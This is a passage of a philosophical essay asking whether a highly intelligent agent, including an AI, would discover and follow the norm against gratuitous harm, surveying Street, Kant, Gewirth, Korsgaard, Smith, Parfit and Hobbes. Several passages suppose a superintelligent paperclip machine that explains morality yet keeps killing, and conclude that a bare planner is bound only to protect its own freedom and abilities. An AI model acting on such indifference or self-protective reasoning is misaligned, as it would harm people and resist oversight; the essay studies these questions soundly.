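Evers and Streumer (2016) object in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* that concepts alone cannot make anything wrong. Suppose a Christian thinks that God rewards benevolence, and that a faith without this belief would not be Christianity. The Christian may be right about what belongs to the faith, but it does not follow that God rewards benevolence, because God may not exist. The concepts guarantee at most that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, moral concepts guarantee only that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is.

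Even moral error theorists, who hold that nothing is right or wrong because moral language refers to properties that do not exist, can accept the weaker claim that recreational slaughter is wrong if anything is. The claim that bachelors are unmarried men needs no such "if", because being a bachelor requires only being an unmarried man. According to most realists, recreational slaughter must have a further property, wrongness, in order to be wrong.

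Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that wrongness requires nothing more than the slaughter itself. Evers and Streumer answer with an "anti-moralist" whose concept "wrong-anti" guides his choices and blame just as "wrong" guides other people's, but applies to stopping someone from killing for fun. If a concept can apply without requiring anything extra of the world, the anti-moralist can claim that his own principles are conceptual truths too. When other people call him irrational, he will reply that they are irrational-anti. Most realists would say that wrongness really exists and wrongness-anti does not, but someone who has said that wrongness requires nothing extra of the world can't give this answer.

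A highly intelligent agent could master both concepts and know what each forbids, but it could not learn which to live by from analysing them further. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau raise a similar problem when they ask why anyone should follow morality instead of "schmorality", a system that lacks some of the fixed points. They call this an excellent question but leave it unanswered because, they say, every form of moral realism faces it. Their theory may therefore explain how an agent could learn the norm against gratuitous harm, but not why it would endorse it.

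Ingram (2015) makes a different objection in *The Moral Fixed Points*. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, anyone who rejects them must have an imperfect grasp of the concepts. Error theorists reject the fixed points, yet seem to understand moral concepts as well as anyone. They agree with realists like Cuneo and Shafer-Landau about what moral claims mean and disagree only about what exists.

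Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that error theorists give up something much more evident than the controversial theories they rely on. Ingram replies that philosophers often do this, for example when they deny that time is real or that people have free will. An error theorist can start with the same moral intuitions as everyone else, look for a theory on which they are true, and give them up only when every candidate seems to fail. This is reasonable even if the conclusion is mistaken.

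*Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency* (Kyriacou, 2017) replies to Ingram that error theorists do see intuitively that torturing children for fun is wrong, but their theory stops them from acknowledging it. On this view, they are competent with the concept of wrongness but mistaken about the status of their own judgments. Kyriacou adds that Ingram has not explained the four signs of conceptual truth. Evers and Streumer do suggest an explanation for one of them: people may find it bewildering to deny the moral fixed points because the error theory is emotionally hard to accept.

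Kyriacou's reply defends the fixed points fairly well, but part of it weakens the argument from intelligence. He suggests that a callous or sadistic character can blind a person to moral truths. As possible support, he cites the view that psychopaths may process a word like "kill" as neutrally as "table". However, prisoners with high psychopathy scores were about as good as others at identifying moral wrongs. If callousness can keep an otherwise brilliant person from seeing a moral truth, intelligence is not enough to find it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau likewise allow that people who reject the fixed points may be highly intelligent, well informed and good at reaching their goals.

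### The comparison with mathematics

Another argument that an intelligent mind would find moral truths relies on a comparison with mathematics rather than on definitions. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics. It could not have learned all of it by observation, since nobody can see or touch a number, so it must be able to discover abstract truths by reasoning. If there are moral truths, they are presumably abstract too, and it would be odd if a mind that had mastered every other abstract subject failed at this one. One can imagine such a mind, just as one can imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, but that does not make it likely.

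Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same comparison. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem will all reach the same result. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, she writes, people and AI have a "decent chance" of agreeing about them. She does not call agreement certain, because nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how to discover them.

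The comparison with mathematics is weakest at the axioms. A proof convinces only those who accept its axioms. For centuries, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's axiom about parallel lines from his other axioms, but in the nineteenth century they found that denying it can also give a consistent geometry. Similarly, an agent might deny that other people's pain matters without contradicting itself. Reasoning would then make its values more coherent without bringing them closer to ours.

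Mathematical mistakes also tend to lead to failed predictions. An engineer who gets the calculus wrong may build a rocket that misses the moon, and then has a reason to check the equations. But an agent that sees nothing wrong with torture can correctly predict everything that will happen when it tortures someone, including the screams and the public outrage, so it won't discover its moral mistake through a failed prediction.

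A defender of the comparison with mathematics can reply that reasoning can give us new beliefs as well as make our existing ones consistent. Mathematicians sometimes accept a new axiom because they see that it is true, and much of pure mathematics, like morality, has no practical test. Perhaps a clever enough mind would also see that pain matters whoever feels it. The norm against gratuitous harm would require very little such insight, since the agent would only have to see that a stranger's pain matters at all, not how much.

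It may be possible to know by reasoning alone that gratuitous harm is wrong, but humans are poor evidence for this. Most people who think they can see that torture is wrong also hate the sight of suffering, so it is hard to tell how much of their certainty comes from reasoning. A better test would be a mind that had never felt sympathy or learned from people who had, but nobody has observed one. If such a mind reached the same conclusion by reasoning alone, the comparison between moral and mathematical knowledge would look much stronger.

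### Moral beliefs that evolution would have produced anyway

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) gives a reason to doubt that human moral beliefs show any insight into objective truths. She begins with how natural selection has influenced what people value. A creature that took kinship as a reason to harm someone would attack its own offspring and leave few descendants. People instead tend to think that they should look after their children, repay those who help them, and shun or punish those who do deliberate harm. Street notes that chimpanzees seem to feel similar urges, such as to help another chimpanzee that has groomed them.

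She then asks how this history relates to the independent moral truths that realists believe in. If they are unrelated, selection could have led people to the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. She compares relying on selection to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the moral truth. Street rejects this as bad science, because moral beliefs that helped people survive and reproduce would have spread whether or not they were true.

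Cuneo and Shafer-Landau quote Street as saying that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that it is wrong to slaughter a baby in front of its captive mother. But she denies that this is true independently of what anyone values. In her view, what an agent has reason to do depends on its values, so a perfectly consistent Caligula could have reason to torture people. This brings her close to Hume, who thought that morality based on sentiment might apply only to human beings.

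Evolution explains a norm against harming one's companions better than a norm that protects everyone. Our ancestors needed their relatives and allies, but they would often have lost nothing by hurting a stranger from far away. Some realists therefore think reason must have helped people reach the wider norm. But people who learned not to hurt their neighbours might simply have assumed that the rule covered strangers too. In the experiment with the Hibbles and the Glerks, people tended to assume that a rule applied to everyone even when the evidence suggested otherwise.

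Realists have answered the dilemma in several ways:

- Cuneo and Shafer-Landau deny that there is any coincidence to explain. Every moral system for beings like us must include the fixed points, so selection could not have led people to a moral system without them. They add that the ability to recognise conceptual truths is probably a by-product of general reasoning, like the ability to do set theory, which is unlikely to have given anyone more children.
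- Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that selection could have favoured moral attitudes that track moral facts after all, and that the three main objections to this idea fail.
- *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common reply that Street's argument proves too much. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something, yet few people think that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

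The answer from the fixed points depends on the claim that they are conceptual truths. If Evers and Streumer are right, evolution might have given people the concept "wrong" instead of "wrong-anti", and Street could ask why that was the better concept to acquire. The comparison with reasons for belief is a bigger problem for Street, but the two cases differ. Selection had some tendency to favour good reasoning about lions, because an animal that drew bad conclusions about where they were would soon be eaten. It is much harder to see how selection would have favoured true beliefs about morality over merely useful ones.

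According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), the version of realism that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends escapes Street's original argument because it does not need selection to have tracked moral truth, but it faces another version of the dilemma.

Another possible answer is that anyone in pain knows directly that pain is bad, without relying on opinions that evolution supplied. Street argues at length against a realist account of pain's badness. Even if she is wrong, the answer would apply only to agents that can feel pain, and they would also have to conclude that others' pain is bad.

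This weakens the evidence from human agreement, though it does not show that there are no moral truths, or that a different kind of mind could not find them. If people condemn cruelty because of how their ancestors lived, their agreement is little evidence of what a mind with another history would think. A machine trained on human writing would add little evidence by agreeing, because it would have learned the belief from us. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such evolutionary challenges also create problems for deciding which values to give AI systems.

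### Knowing that something is wrong without caring

Suppose an intelligent agent discovers that gratuitous harm is wrong. Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges this has some motivation to refrain, while externalists think a person can make the judgment and feel none.

Häggström's argument needs more than internalism, because it requires moral knowledge to determine what the agent does. Sekatskaya objects that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. People can break moral laws, unlike the laws of physics, and we blame them for it because they could have done otherwise. Corabi (2017) suggests in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* that a superintelligence that reasoned about morality might adopt conflicting goals and be unable to act at all.

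But a slight motivation would be enough to prevent a lot of gratuitous harm. If judging the act wrong adds a motivation *m* against it, the agent scores the act as *g* − *wh* − *m*. Suppose that *m* is 0.01, the victim would lose 50 and the agent would gain nothing. An indifferent agent, with a *w* of zero, scores the act at −0.01 and refrains. A malicious agent with a *w* of −0.001 scores it at 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04, and does the harm. So if internalism is true, judging gratuitous harm wrong could be enough to stop an indifferent agent but not a malicious one.

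The usual objection to internalism is that there could be amoralists, people who understand morality very well but are completely unmoved by it. Dung imagines a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good advice, but has no inclination to follow that advice. People with psychopathy may be real examples. If amoralists make sincere moral judgments, internalism is false.

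Internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this professor, but they deny that he really judges anything to be wrong. They might say that he lacks a full grasp of the concept of wrongness, or that when he calls cruelty "wrong", he means only that other people call it wrong. Dung infers that internalism is a claim about when to describe someone as making a moral judgment, and that it does not predict that learning about morality will cause anyone to care.

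Given this distinction, the machine that turns people into paperclips could say that killing is wrong, explain why better than any philosopher, and keep killing. Internalism does not rule this out. It implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgment, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

The argument from moral knowledge thus depends on what "know" means. If an agent knows that cruelty is wrong whenever it can explain and apply the norm correctly, intelligence should produce that knowledge, but the amoral professor also has it. If knowing also requires being moved, then anyone who knows is moved by definition, but nothing has shown that intelligence produces this kind of knowledge. Insisting that a true superintelligence would have every kind of knowledge, including this one, would make it moral by definition, as the wide sense of "intelligent" does.

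Many internalists defend a weaker view, on which moral judgments motivate only agents who meet some further condition. If that condition is psychological normality, the view implies nothing about an agent whose psychology is nothing like ours. Another possible condition is practical rationality, which an agent that is merely good at reaching its goals might lack, depending on what practical rationality involves. Some internalists also think that other motives can override moral motivation, which would matter more for a malicious agent than for an indifferent one.

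### What follows if only some of the claims are true

The table shows what to expect of a highly intelligent agent that has people to learn from but starts with no particular concern for them. In it, "knows" means only that the agent has correctly worked out that gratuitous harm is wrong.

| What is true | Does it learn the norm? | Does it endorse it? | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no moral truths | Yes, by studying what people condemn | Only if something else leads it to care | When it has some other reason to |
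| There are moral truths, but intelligence does not reveal them | Yes, though it may not know that the norm is true | Only if something else leads it to care | When it has some other reason to |
| It knows the truth, but the knowledge does not move it | Yes | Only if it also wants to do what is right | When it has some other reason to |
| It knows the truth, and the knowledge moves it a little | Yes | Yes, at least weakly | Yes if it is otherwise indifferent, but perhaps not if it is malicious |
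| It knows the truth, and the knowledge always decides what it does | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Internalism could also be true without moral realism. Many philosophers think moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing facts. This would explain why moral judgments motivate people. An agent that sincerely condemned cruelty would then have some motive to avoid it. But there would be no moral fact for a more intelligent agent to discover, so greater intelligence would give it no reason to start condemning cruelty.

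Even an agent that always did what was right might do things that most people would find appalling. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a world in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed this morality might turn all available matter, including human beings, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. The norm against gratuitous harm would not rule this out, because killing people would serve the superintelligence's aim.

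Philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality disagree about how much of the argument to accept. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41% towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If views on the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. Even those who hold both views could doubt that intelligence alone would lead an agent to make sincere moral judgments.

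## Whether being a rational agent commits one to the norm

Some philosophers, known as constitutivists, hope to justify morality by finding aims or standards that are part of acting at all, so that anything that acts is already committed to them. Chess has an aim of this kind, since someone who moves the pieces without trying to checkmate the opponent isn't playing chess at all. Constitutivism doesn't require that there be moral facts for an agent to discover, or that the agent start out kind.

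Constitutivism would also explain why intelligence might matter. If hurting a stranger for nothing contradicted something that every agent accepts, a more intelligent agent would be more likely to notice the contradiction. That would be a problem for the orthogonality thesis, provided that agents who notice such contradictions also resolve them.

Whether being a rational agent commits one to the norm depends largely on what counts as an agent. A bare planner, such as the paperclip machine, has goals, forms accurate beliefs and chooses effective means. Human agents also ask themselves whether their desires are worth acting on, and they answer to one another for what they do.

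### Kant's test of universal law

Kant's best-known test asks whether you could will that everyone act as you propose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* divides it into four steps. First, you state your maxim, the principle you are acting on, including your purpose. Second, you imagine that everyone follows it as if by a law of nature. Third, you ask whether such a world is conceivable. Fourth, if it is, you ask whether you could rationally will to act on your maxim in it.

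Borrowing money on a false promise fails at the third step. If everyone did this when short of money, nobody would believe such promises, so the borrower's plan relies on a practice that could not exist in the world he is imagining. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception. Refusing ever to help anyone fails only at the fourth step, which they call a contradiction in the will. A world without help is conceivable, but you cannot rationally will it, because your own purposes may require help.

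Violence passes the third step. As the philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), promising is a practice that dies out if everyone abuses it, but killing depends only on the laws of nature and works however many people do it. A world where everyone treads on any toes in their way would be painful but conceivable.

Korsgaard prefers a more practical reading of the third step, on which a maxim fails if everyone acting on it would defeat its purpose. This rules out some violence. A man who plans to murder a rival for a job wants to keep the job, which he could not do if everyone who wanted a job killed whoever held it. But this works only if the killer wants something that lasts. Someone who kills out of hatred or for revenge wants an immediate result, which he would get even if everyone did the same. Korsgaard admits that it is difficult to find a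 contradiction in such cases. A sadist's enjoyment is just as immediate, so Kant's third step works worst on malicious harm, the kind that most people think is most obviously wrong.

The fourth step is stronger. Pauline Kleingeld's *A Contradiction of the Right Kind* (2018) discusses Barbara Herman's argument that anyone who wills anything must also will the conditions for remaining an agent. One of those conditions is that other people do not kill you whenever it suits them. A person therefore cannot consistently will a world in which everyone kills for convenience, and a sadist cannot will a world in which everyone hurts whomever they like, since he would be among the victims.

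Herman worried that a contradiction in the will might be too weak to rule out every murder. Kant associated it with duties that leave some latitude, such as the duty to help others, which does not require helping everyone all the time. If the duty not to kill also left latitude, an occasional murder might be acceptable. Kleingeld replies with an example in which two medical students revising for exams help nobody for a week. Immanuela has a policy of helping people and would stop work for an injured hiker. Her brother Vic has a policy of helping nobody, and would kill the hiker if her knocking annoyed him. Kant's latitude covers only how Immanuela carries out her good policy, and never permits anyone to act on Vic's. This seems right, so if a policy of gratuitous harm fails at the fourth step, acting on it is always wrong.

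Indifferent harm raises a further difficulty, because it is unclear what maxim Hume's careless walker is acting on. His purpose is to get home, and the maxim "I will take this road to get home" passes every step of Kant's test. He has no purpose in treading on the stranger's toes, so they do not appear in his maxim. He fails the test only if his maxim is more general, such as "I will ignore other people's pain when I decide where to step". Kleingeld allows that people's real maxims may be roughly this general, and may amount to putting their own interests above everyone else's.

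The fourth step also assumes that the agent has something to lose. Human beings are easily hurt, and Kant thought that they want their own happiness by natural necessity. A machine that felt no pain could accept a world in which everyone ignored pain, though it might object to one in which everyone destroyed machines for fun.

A clever planner could also ask why it should care what would happen if everyone acted as it does, since it knows they won't. Korsgaard stresses that an immoral maxim involves a contradiction only when it is made a universal law. Kant's test therefore does not explain why a rational being must obey it. Kant tried to explain that later in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, with an argument about freedom.

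### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he could get to morality from the bare fact that an agent acts for purposes. He set out the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Based on the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, it runs like this:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
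3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve almost any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with them, so I have a right to them.
6. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that all agents have it.
7. I ought to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone my actions affect.

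"Good" in the second step means worth pursuing in the agent's own view, whether or not it is morally good. A burglar, for example, thinks breaking into a house is worth doing, or he would not do it. Freedom means controlling what one does by one's own unforced choice, and well-being includes life, health and physical integrity, so the conclusion rules out torture and most other gratuitous harm. It applies less clearly to babies and dogs, since the rights belong to beings who act, or will act, for purposes. Gewirth claims to have proved only that every agent must believe in these rights or contradict itself, not that anyone actually has them.

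The argument's problems begin at its fifth step. *Gewirth's Argument* (Pomona College, 2021) sets out the proof. If I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, I accept that they may take them away, and so that I may be without them. This contradicts my earlier claim that I must have them.

"Must" and "may" do not clearly conflict here. "I must have freedom" means that I cannot achieve my purposes without it, and "others may take it away" means that they would not be breaking any rule I recognise. A chess player needs her opponent to leave her queen alone and tries to protect it, but she doesn't think he ought to leave it alone. An agent could likewise see everyone else as an opponent and protect its freedom without ever claiming a right to anything.

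Gewirth could reply that the right in the fifth step is not yet moral. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, he calls it prudential and says that it becomes moral only when the agent has to admit that everybody else has it too. But then the argument works only if "right" changes its meaning along the way. If my claim to a right expresses only what I need for my own purposes, consistency requires me to accept only that other agents have needs of their own. I can agree that the stranger needs me to stay off his toes as much as I would need him to stay off mine, and still have no reason to stay off them. If the claim instead means that my needs give other people a reason to act, then their needs do give me one, but nothing in the first four steps requires me to make that claim.

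A highly intelligent agent might also try to avoid the norm by claiming rights only for itself, on the ground that it is so intelligent. Gewirth has a good answer to this. If the agent were less intelligent, it would still have purposes and need freedom, so it would still have to claim rights. Its intelligence therefore cannot be the ground of the claim. But this answer works only if the agent has to claim rights at all.

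Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows, but only after they added premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is, roughly, that if something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, then it ought to come about wherever it is possible. This "ought" is not tied to any particular agent. The proof uses this premise to derive that my freedom and well-being ought to be possible, and then that nobody ought to interfere with them.

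The proof is valid, and it shows that the controversial step is the one from "this is necessary for me" to "this ought to happen". An agent can think the first without thinking the second, and does not have to think that the "ought" binds everyone else either. The chess player, for example, does not think that the world ought to preserve her queen. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they wanted only to show that a computer can represent a theory this complicated, not to defend Gewirth.

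András Kornai proposed using Gewirth's principle as a safeguard for advanced AI, on the grounds that a machine that recognised itself and human beings as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. A machine given all of the premises could certainly derive the principle. But without the extra premise about what ought to happen, it could reason flawlessly and never reach it.

A contradiction may not matter much to the machine, either. In an essay on why people who reject moral facts should do ethics, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why they should mind being inconsistent. One common answer is that other people can exploit an inconsistent agent. If it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, someone can charge it a penny for each swap until it has no money left. Carlsmith thinks this answer is an inadequate defence of ethical theorizing. It helps Gewirth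 even less, because an agent that claims rights for itself and denies them to a stranger does not usually lose money by doing so.

### Korsgaard's argument from valuing oneself

In her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard starts from the fact that a person who feels an impulse can step back and ask whether to act on it, which a bare planner may not do. Once she asks, she needs a reason. Korsgaard thinks people find their reasons in what she calls practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves. A woman may have a reason to stay up all night because she is a mother, or to refuse a bribe because she is a judge.

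A person can give up most of these identities, but she needs at least one, because without any she would have no reason to do anything. She has this need because she is human, meaning a creature that has to reflect before it acts. Korsgaard concludes that if she treats any of her reasons as real, she must also value her own humanity, which is their source.

This is not obviously right, because what makes something valuable to us need not be valuable itself. A glass of water is good for someone because she is thirsty, but she does not have to value her thirst. Similarly, the paperclip machine could want paperclips without valuing its own wanting, and could melt itself down if that would produce more paperclips. In a later essay, *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says that we express the value we place on ourselves when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, and so worth pursuing.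 But the machine can pursue paperclips without thinking that they are good absolutely.

Even if the argument is sound up to this point, it shows only that each person must value her own humanity. Korsgaard denies that consistency then requires each person to value other people's humanity too. Consistency requires me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons just as mine gives me reasons, but it "does not force me to share in your reasons". She finds this gap in Gewirth's argument and in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism*. She adds that even if an argument from consistency worked, it would give the wrong result, because I would owe it to myself, not to you, to treat you well.

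Korsgaard's own solution is to deny that reasons are private. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that there can't be a language that only its speaker could understand. A word has a meaning only if it is possible to use it wrongly, and a speaker could never use a wholly private word wrongly. Korsgaard thinks reasons, like meanings, are relations between people. If I call your name in the street, you can still walk on, but you are now ignoring me. You will probably feel you owe me an explanation, such as that you are late for an appointment. Likewise, if someone is tormenting a stranger and the stranger asks, "How would you like it?", the tormentor has heard a reason to stop.

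Wittgenstein's argument supports less than Korsgaard needs. It suggests that other people must be able to understand my reasons, but they can understand a reason without having it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him. Likewise, a tormentor can understand the stranger's plea without having a reason to stop, and a cruel one may enjoy hearing it. Ben-Moshe says in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* that philosophers have repeatedly criticised this part of Korsgaard's argument. Ben-Moshe defends a more limited version of her conclusion using the ideas of Adam Smith, who based morality on our ability to enter into other people's feelings. This may well repair the argument for human beings, but it reintroduces sympathy, which an indifferent agent lacks.

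Korsgaard's examples also describe how people feel. She says ignoring someone who calls your name takes some effort, "a sense of rebellion". That is true for most people, but a person with psychopathy may need very little effort, and a machine could understand every word without feeling any pull to stop. Korsgaard does not expect all intelligent beings to reach the same answers. She thinks alien scientists would share our concepts of the right and the good, because they too would have to decide what to believe and do, but might reach different conclusions about what is right and good.

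### Smith's ideal agent

In articles from 2013 and 2015, the philosopher Michael Smith starts with what makes something a good example of its kind. A good toaster, for example, toasts well. According to Smith, an agent is something that learns about the world and uses what it learns to satisfy its desires. An ideal agent would do both as well as possible, whatever it wanted. His argument is especially relevant here because a highly intelligent agent would come close to this ideal.

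An agent's ability to satisfy her desires can conflict with her ability to know the world. Suppose a woman wants to believe that her team will win. She could satisfy this desire by ignoring the league table, but then she would know less about the world. Smith infers that an ideal agent would also want not to interfere with her own thinking. She will still need her abilities tomorrow, so she would want to help her later self keep them. Smith then argues that it would be arbitrary to care about her later self's abilities and not about other people's. An ideal agent would therefore want to help everyone to have these abilities, and not to interfere when they use them. Smith thinks that what we have reason to do depends on what ideal versions of us would want, and concludes that we all have a reason not to harm others.

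Critics, including Michael Bukoski in 2016, have objected to how Smith derives these desires. An agent can avoid wishful thinking without a special desire to avoid it. She might have no desires about what to believe, just as a calculator has none. Or she might want to protect her thinking only as a means to her other goals. The paperclip machine, for example, has a strong reason to see the world accurately, because false beliefs about steel would lead it to make fewer paperclips.

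The step from the agent's later self to other people is weaker still. Her later self will normally continue her projects, so she has a reason to look after it whatever those projects are. A stranger has different projects, which may not help hers or may get in their way. The paperclip machine would protect its own future abilities because they will produce paperclips, but this gives it no reason to protect the abilities of a human being who makes none. Smith needs an ideal agent to value these abilities for their own sake, in anyone who has them. An agent that did so would certainly have a reason not to torture anyone, but assuming that an ideal agent would do so is close to assuming what Smith set out to prove.

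### Future Tuesdays and a coherent Caligula

These arguments all try to show that a cruel or indifferent agent makes some mistake by its own standards. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that someone can be irrational without making any such mistake. His example was a man who is indifferent to pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. This man has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will be just as bad on Tuesday and that he will be the one to feel it, and he does not think that Tuesdays are special. His preferences are also consistent, but Parfit considered them irrational because they distinguish arbitrarily between Tuesdays and other days.

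If Parfit is right, rationality involves more than consistency, and perhaps indifference to other people is irrational in the same way as indifference to one's own pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit also imagined a man who cares about suffering within a mile of him but hardly at all about suffering further away, which seems just as arbitrary. Caring about a pain only if it is one's own might seem arbitrary too, but whose pain it is affects who has to bear it, while the day of the week doesn't affect anything that matters in the example. One can therefore think that the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays is irrational and still doubt that a selfish man is.

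Street, who thinks that an agent's reasons depend on its own values, rejects Parfit's starting point. But she also thinks that an agent can be wrong about its reasons, as *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains. Someone who has decided to get to Rome immediately has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't realized that flying is the only way. Someone who wants a bowl of chili but is allergic to the nuts in it has more reason to refuse it, because she cares more deeply about living a long and healthy life.

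Many real torturers could be criticized on this basis, since most of them also care about friends, fairness or their own self-respect. But the perfectly consistent Caligula values torture for its own sake and has no conflicting values, so on Street's view he makes no mistake. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes this as a familiar complaint against views like hers, and adds a case closer to indifference. If an agent saw no reason to save a drowning child, even though it would lose nothing by doing so, it is unclear whether Street could say that it had a reason.

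Street accepts the result about Caligula. Her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) is an attempt to weaken the intuition behind Parfit's example. She thinks the man in the example seems irrational only because we have not imagined him in enough detail. If he stayed indifferent to his pain when Tuesday came, he would be calm during it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He might not really be suffering, and then his choice would make sense.

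Richard Chappell answered on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). He points out that Street's man, whom she calls Indy, has a different experience on Tuesdays than on other days, so he may be avoiding suffering like anyone else. To test this, Chappell has Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. On the Tuesday, a machine would first convince him that it was Wednesday, so that he could not detach himself from the pain. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

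Chappell's reply is convincing about Indy, but it does not apply to Caligula. Indy seemed reasonable because he might not really be suffering, whereas Caligula's victims do suffer, and their suffering is what he wants. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays seems so foolish because he brings suffering on himself, which Caligula does not do. Anyone who calls Caligula irrational has to say that other people's pain gives him a reason not to cause it, whatever he values. That may be true, but it is a form of realism about reasons, and it again raises the question of whether an intelligent agent would find such reasons and care about them.

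### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raised an objection in 2006 that applies to constitutivism in general. Suppose Korsgaard or Smith shows that every agent must have certain aims. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which resembles an agent closely but lacks those aims. If told that it is not an agent, the shmagent can ask why it should want to be one. Similarly, the rules of chess determine how to play chess, but they don't give you a reason to play it instead of a slightly different game.

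Constitutivists often reply that one can stop playing chess but cannot stop being an agent, since even asking for a reason to be an agent is something agents do. Enoch objected that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to try to win it. For example, a prisoner forced to play chess every day may not care about checkmate.

Two philosophers have since argued that the objection is weaker than it looks. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), says that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the standards of agency get their authority. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* that being an agent can give someone reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right, since a parent can have a reason to feed her child even if she had no reason to become a parent.

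But Paakkunainen's point helps only with beings that are agents in the relevant sense. If anything that pursues goals effectively is an agent, then the paperclip machine is one, but its agency commits it to little more than taking the means to its ends. A good deal of morality may follow if an agent must also value itself as a source of reasons and treat other people's reasons as its own, but then the machine is a shmagent, which lacks these features and can plan, invent and persuade just as well without them. Its makers did not have to include them, and the machine does not need a reason to lack them.

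### Which agents the arguments would bind

| Argument | What it requires of the agent | What it implies for a bare planner |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's universal law | It cares whether everyone could act as it does, and would lose something if they did | Nothing |
| Gewirth's rights | It treats its own needs as giving other people reasons | It should protect its own freedom and well-being |
| Korsgaard's humanity | It values itself as the source of its reasons and shares other people's reasons | Nothing |
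| Smith's ideal agent | It values the abilities of all agents for their own sake | It should usually protect its own abilities |
| Parfit's Tuesdays | It responds to reasons that do not depend on its goals | Nothing |
| Street's coherence | Its choices fit its own values | It should take the means to its ends, even if it is Caligula |

The reasons that would bind any planner are reasons to stay free, preserve its ability to think and avoid working against its own goals. They all concern the planner itself, not anyone it might harm.

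The parts that would protect a victim require an agent with more specific features, most of which belong to social beings. For example, people demand things of each other, give each other reasons and find it hard to ignore someone who calls their name. The philosopher Jack Samuel considers the possibility that agency is entirely social, an idea that goes back to Fichte and Hegel. On this view, one becomes an agent only by recognising other agents and being recognised by them. If that is right, a mind that had developed alone would not be an agent, but it might still be very good at getting what it wanted.

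## Whether agents who deal with each other would arrive at the norm

A planner that cares about nobody may still need other people's help and have to live among people who can hurt it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought this was reason enough to behave well. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), he derives rules of conduct from each person's wish to stay alive. One of them, that people should punish only to correct the offender or to guide others, comes very close to the norm against gratuitous harm. Hobbes says that hurting someone "without reason" tends to bring on war and is commonly called cruelty.

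Hobbes's next rule helps to explain why. It forbids showing hatred or contempt for anyone, because most people would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. Someone who treads on a stranger's toes for no gain may therefore start a fight that does him serious harm. This gives him a reason not to do it even if he has no sympathy for the stranger, provided the stranger can hit back.

### Hobbes's reply to the fool

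Hobbes imagines an opponent, the "Foole", who accepts that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them. The Foole asks why it should be unreasonable to break an agreement when he would gain by it. His most extreme example is an heir who kills his own father, the king, to get the throne.

Hobbes answers that we should judge an act by what the agent could expect, not by how it turns out. A gambler who stakes his house on one number is foolish even if he wins. Hobbes also argues that nobody can survive alone among enemies, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join a group, or stay in it, only if the others are mistaken about him, and he cannot count on their mistakes. If the heir succeeded, other people would learn from his success to take the throne from him in the same way.

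This reply works better against someone who hurts others for nothing than against the fool. A man who hurts his companions for no gain risks losing them without the fool's chance of winning a kingdom.

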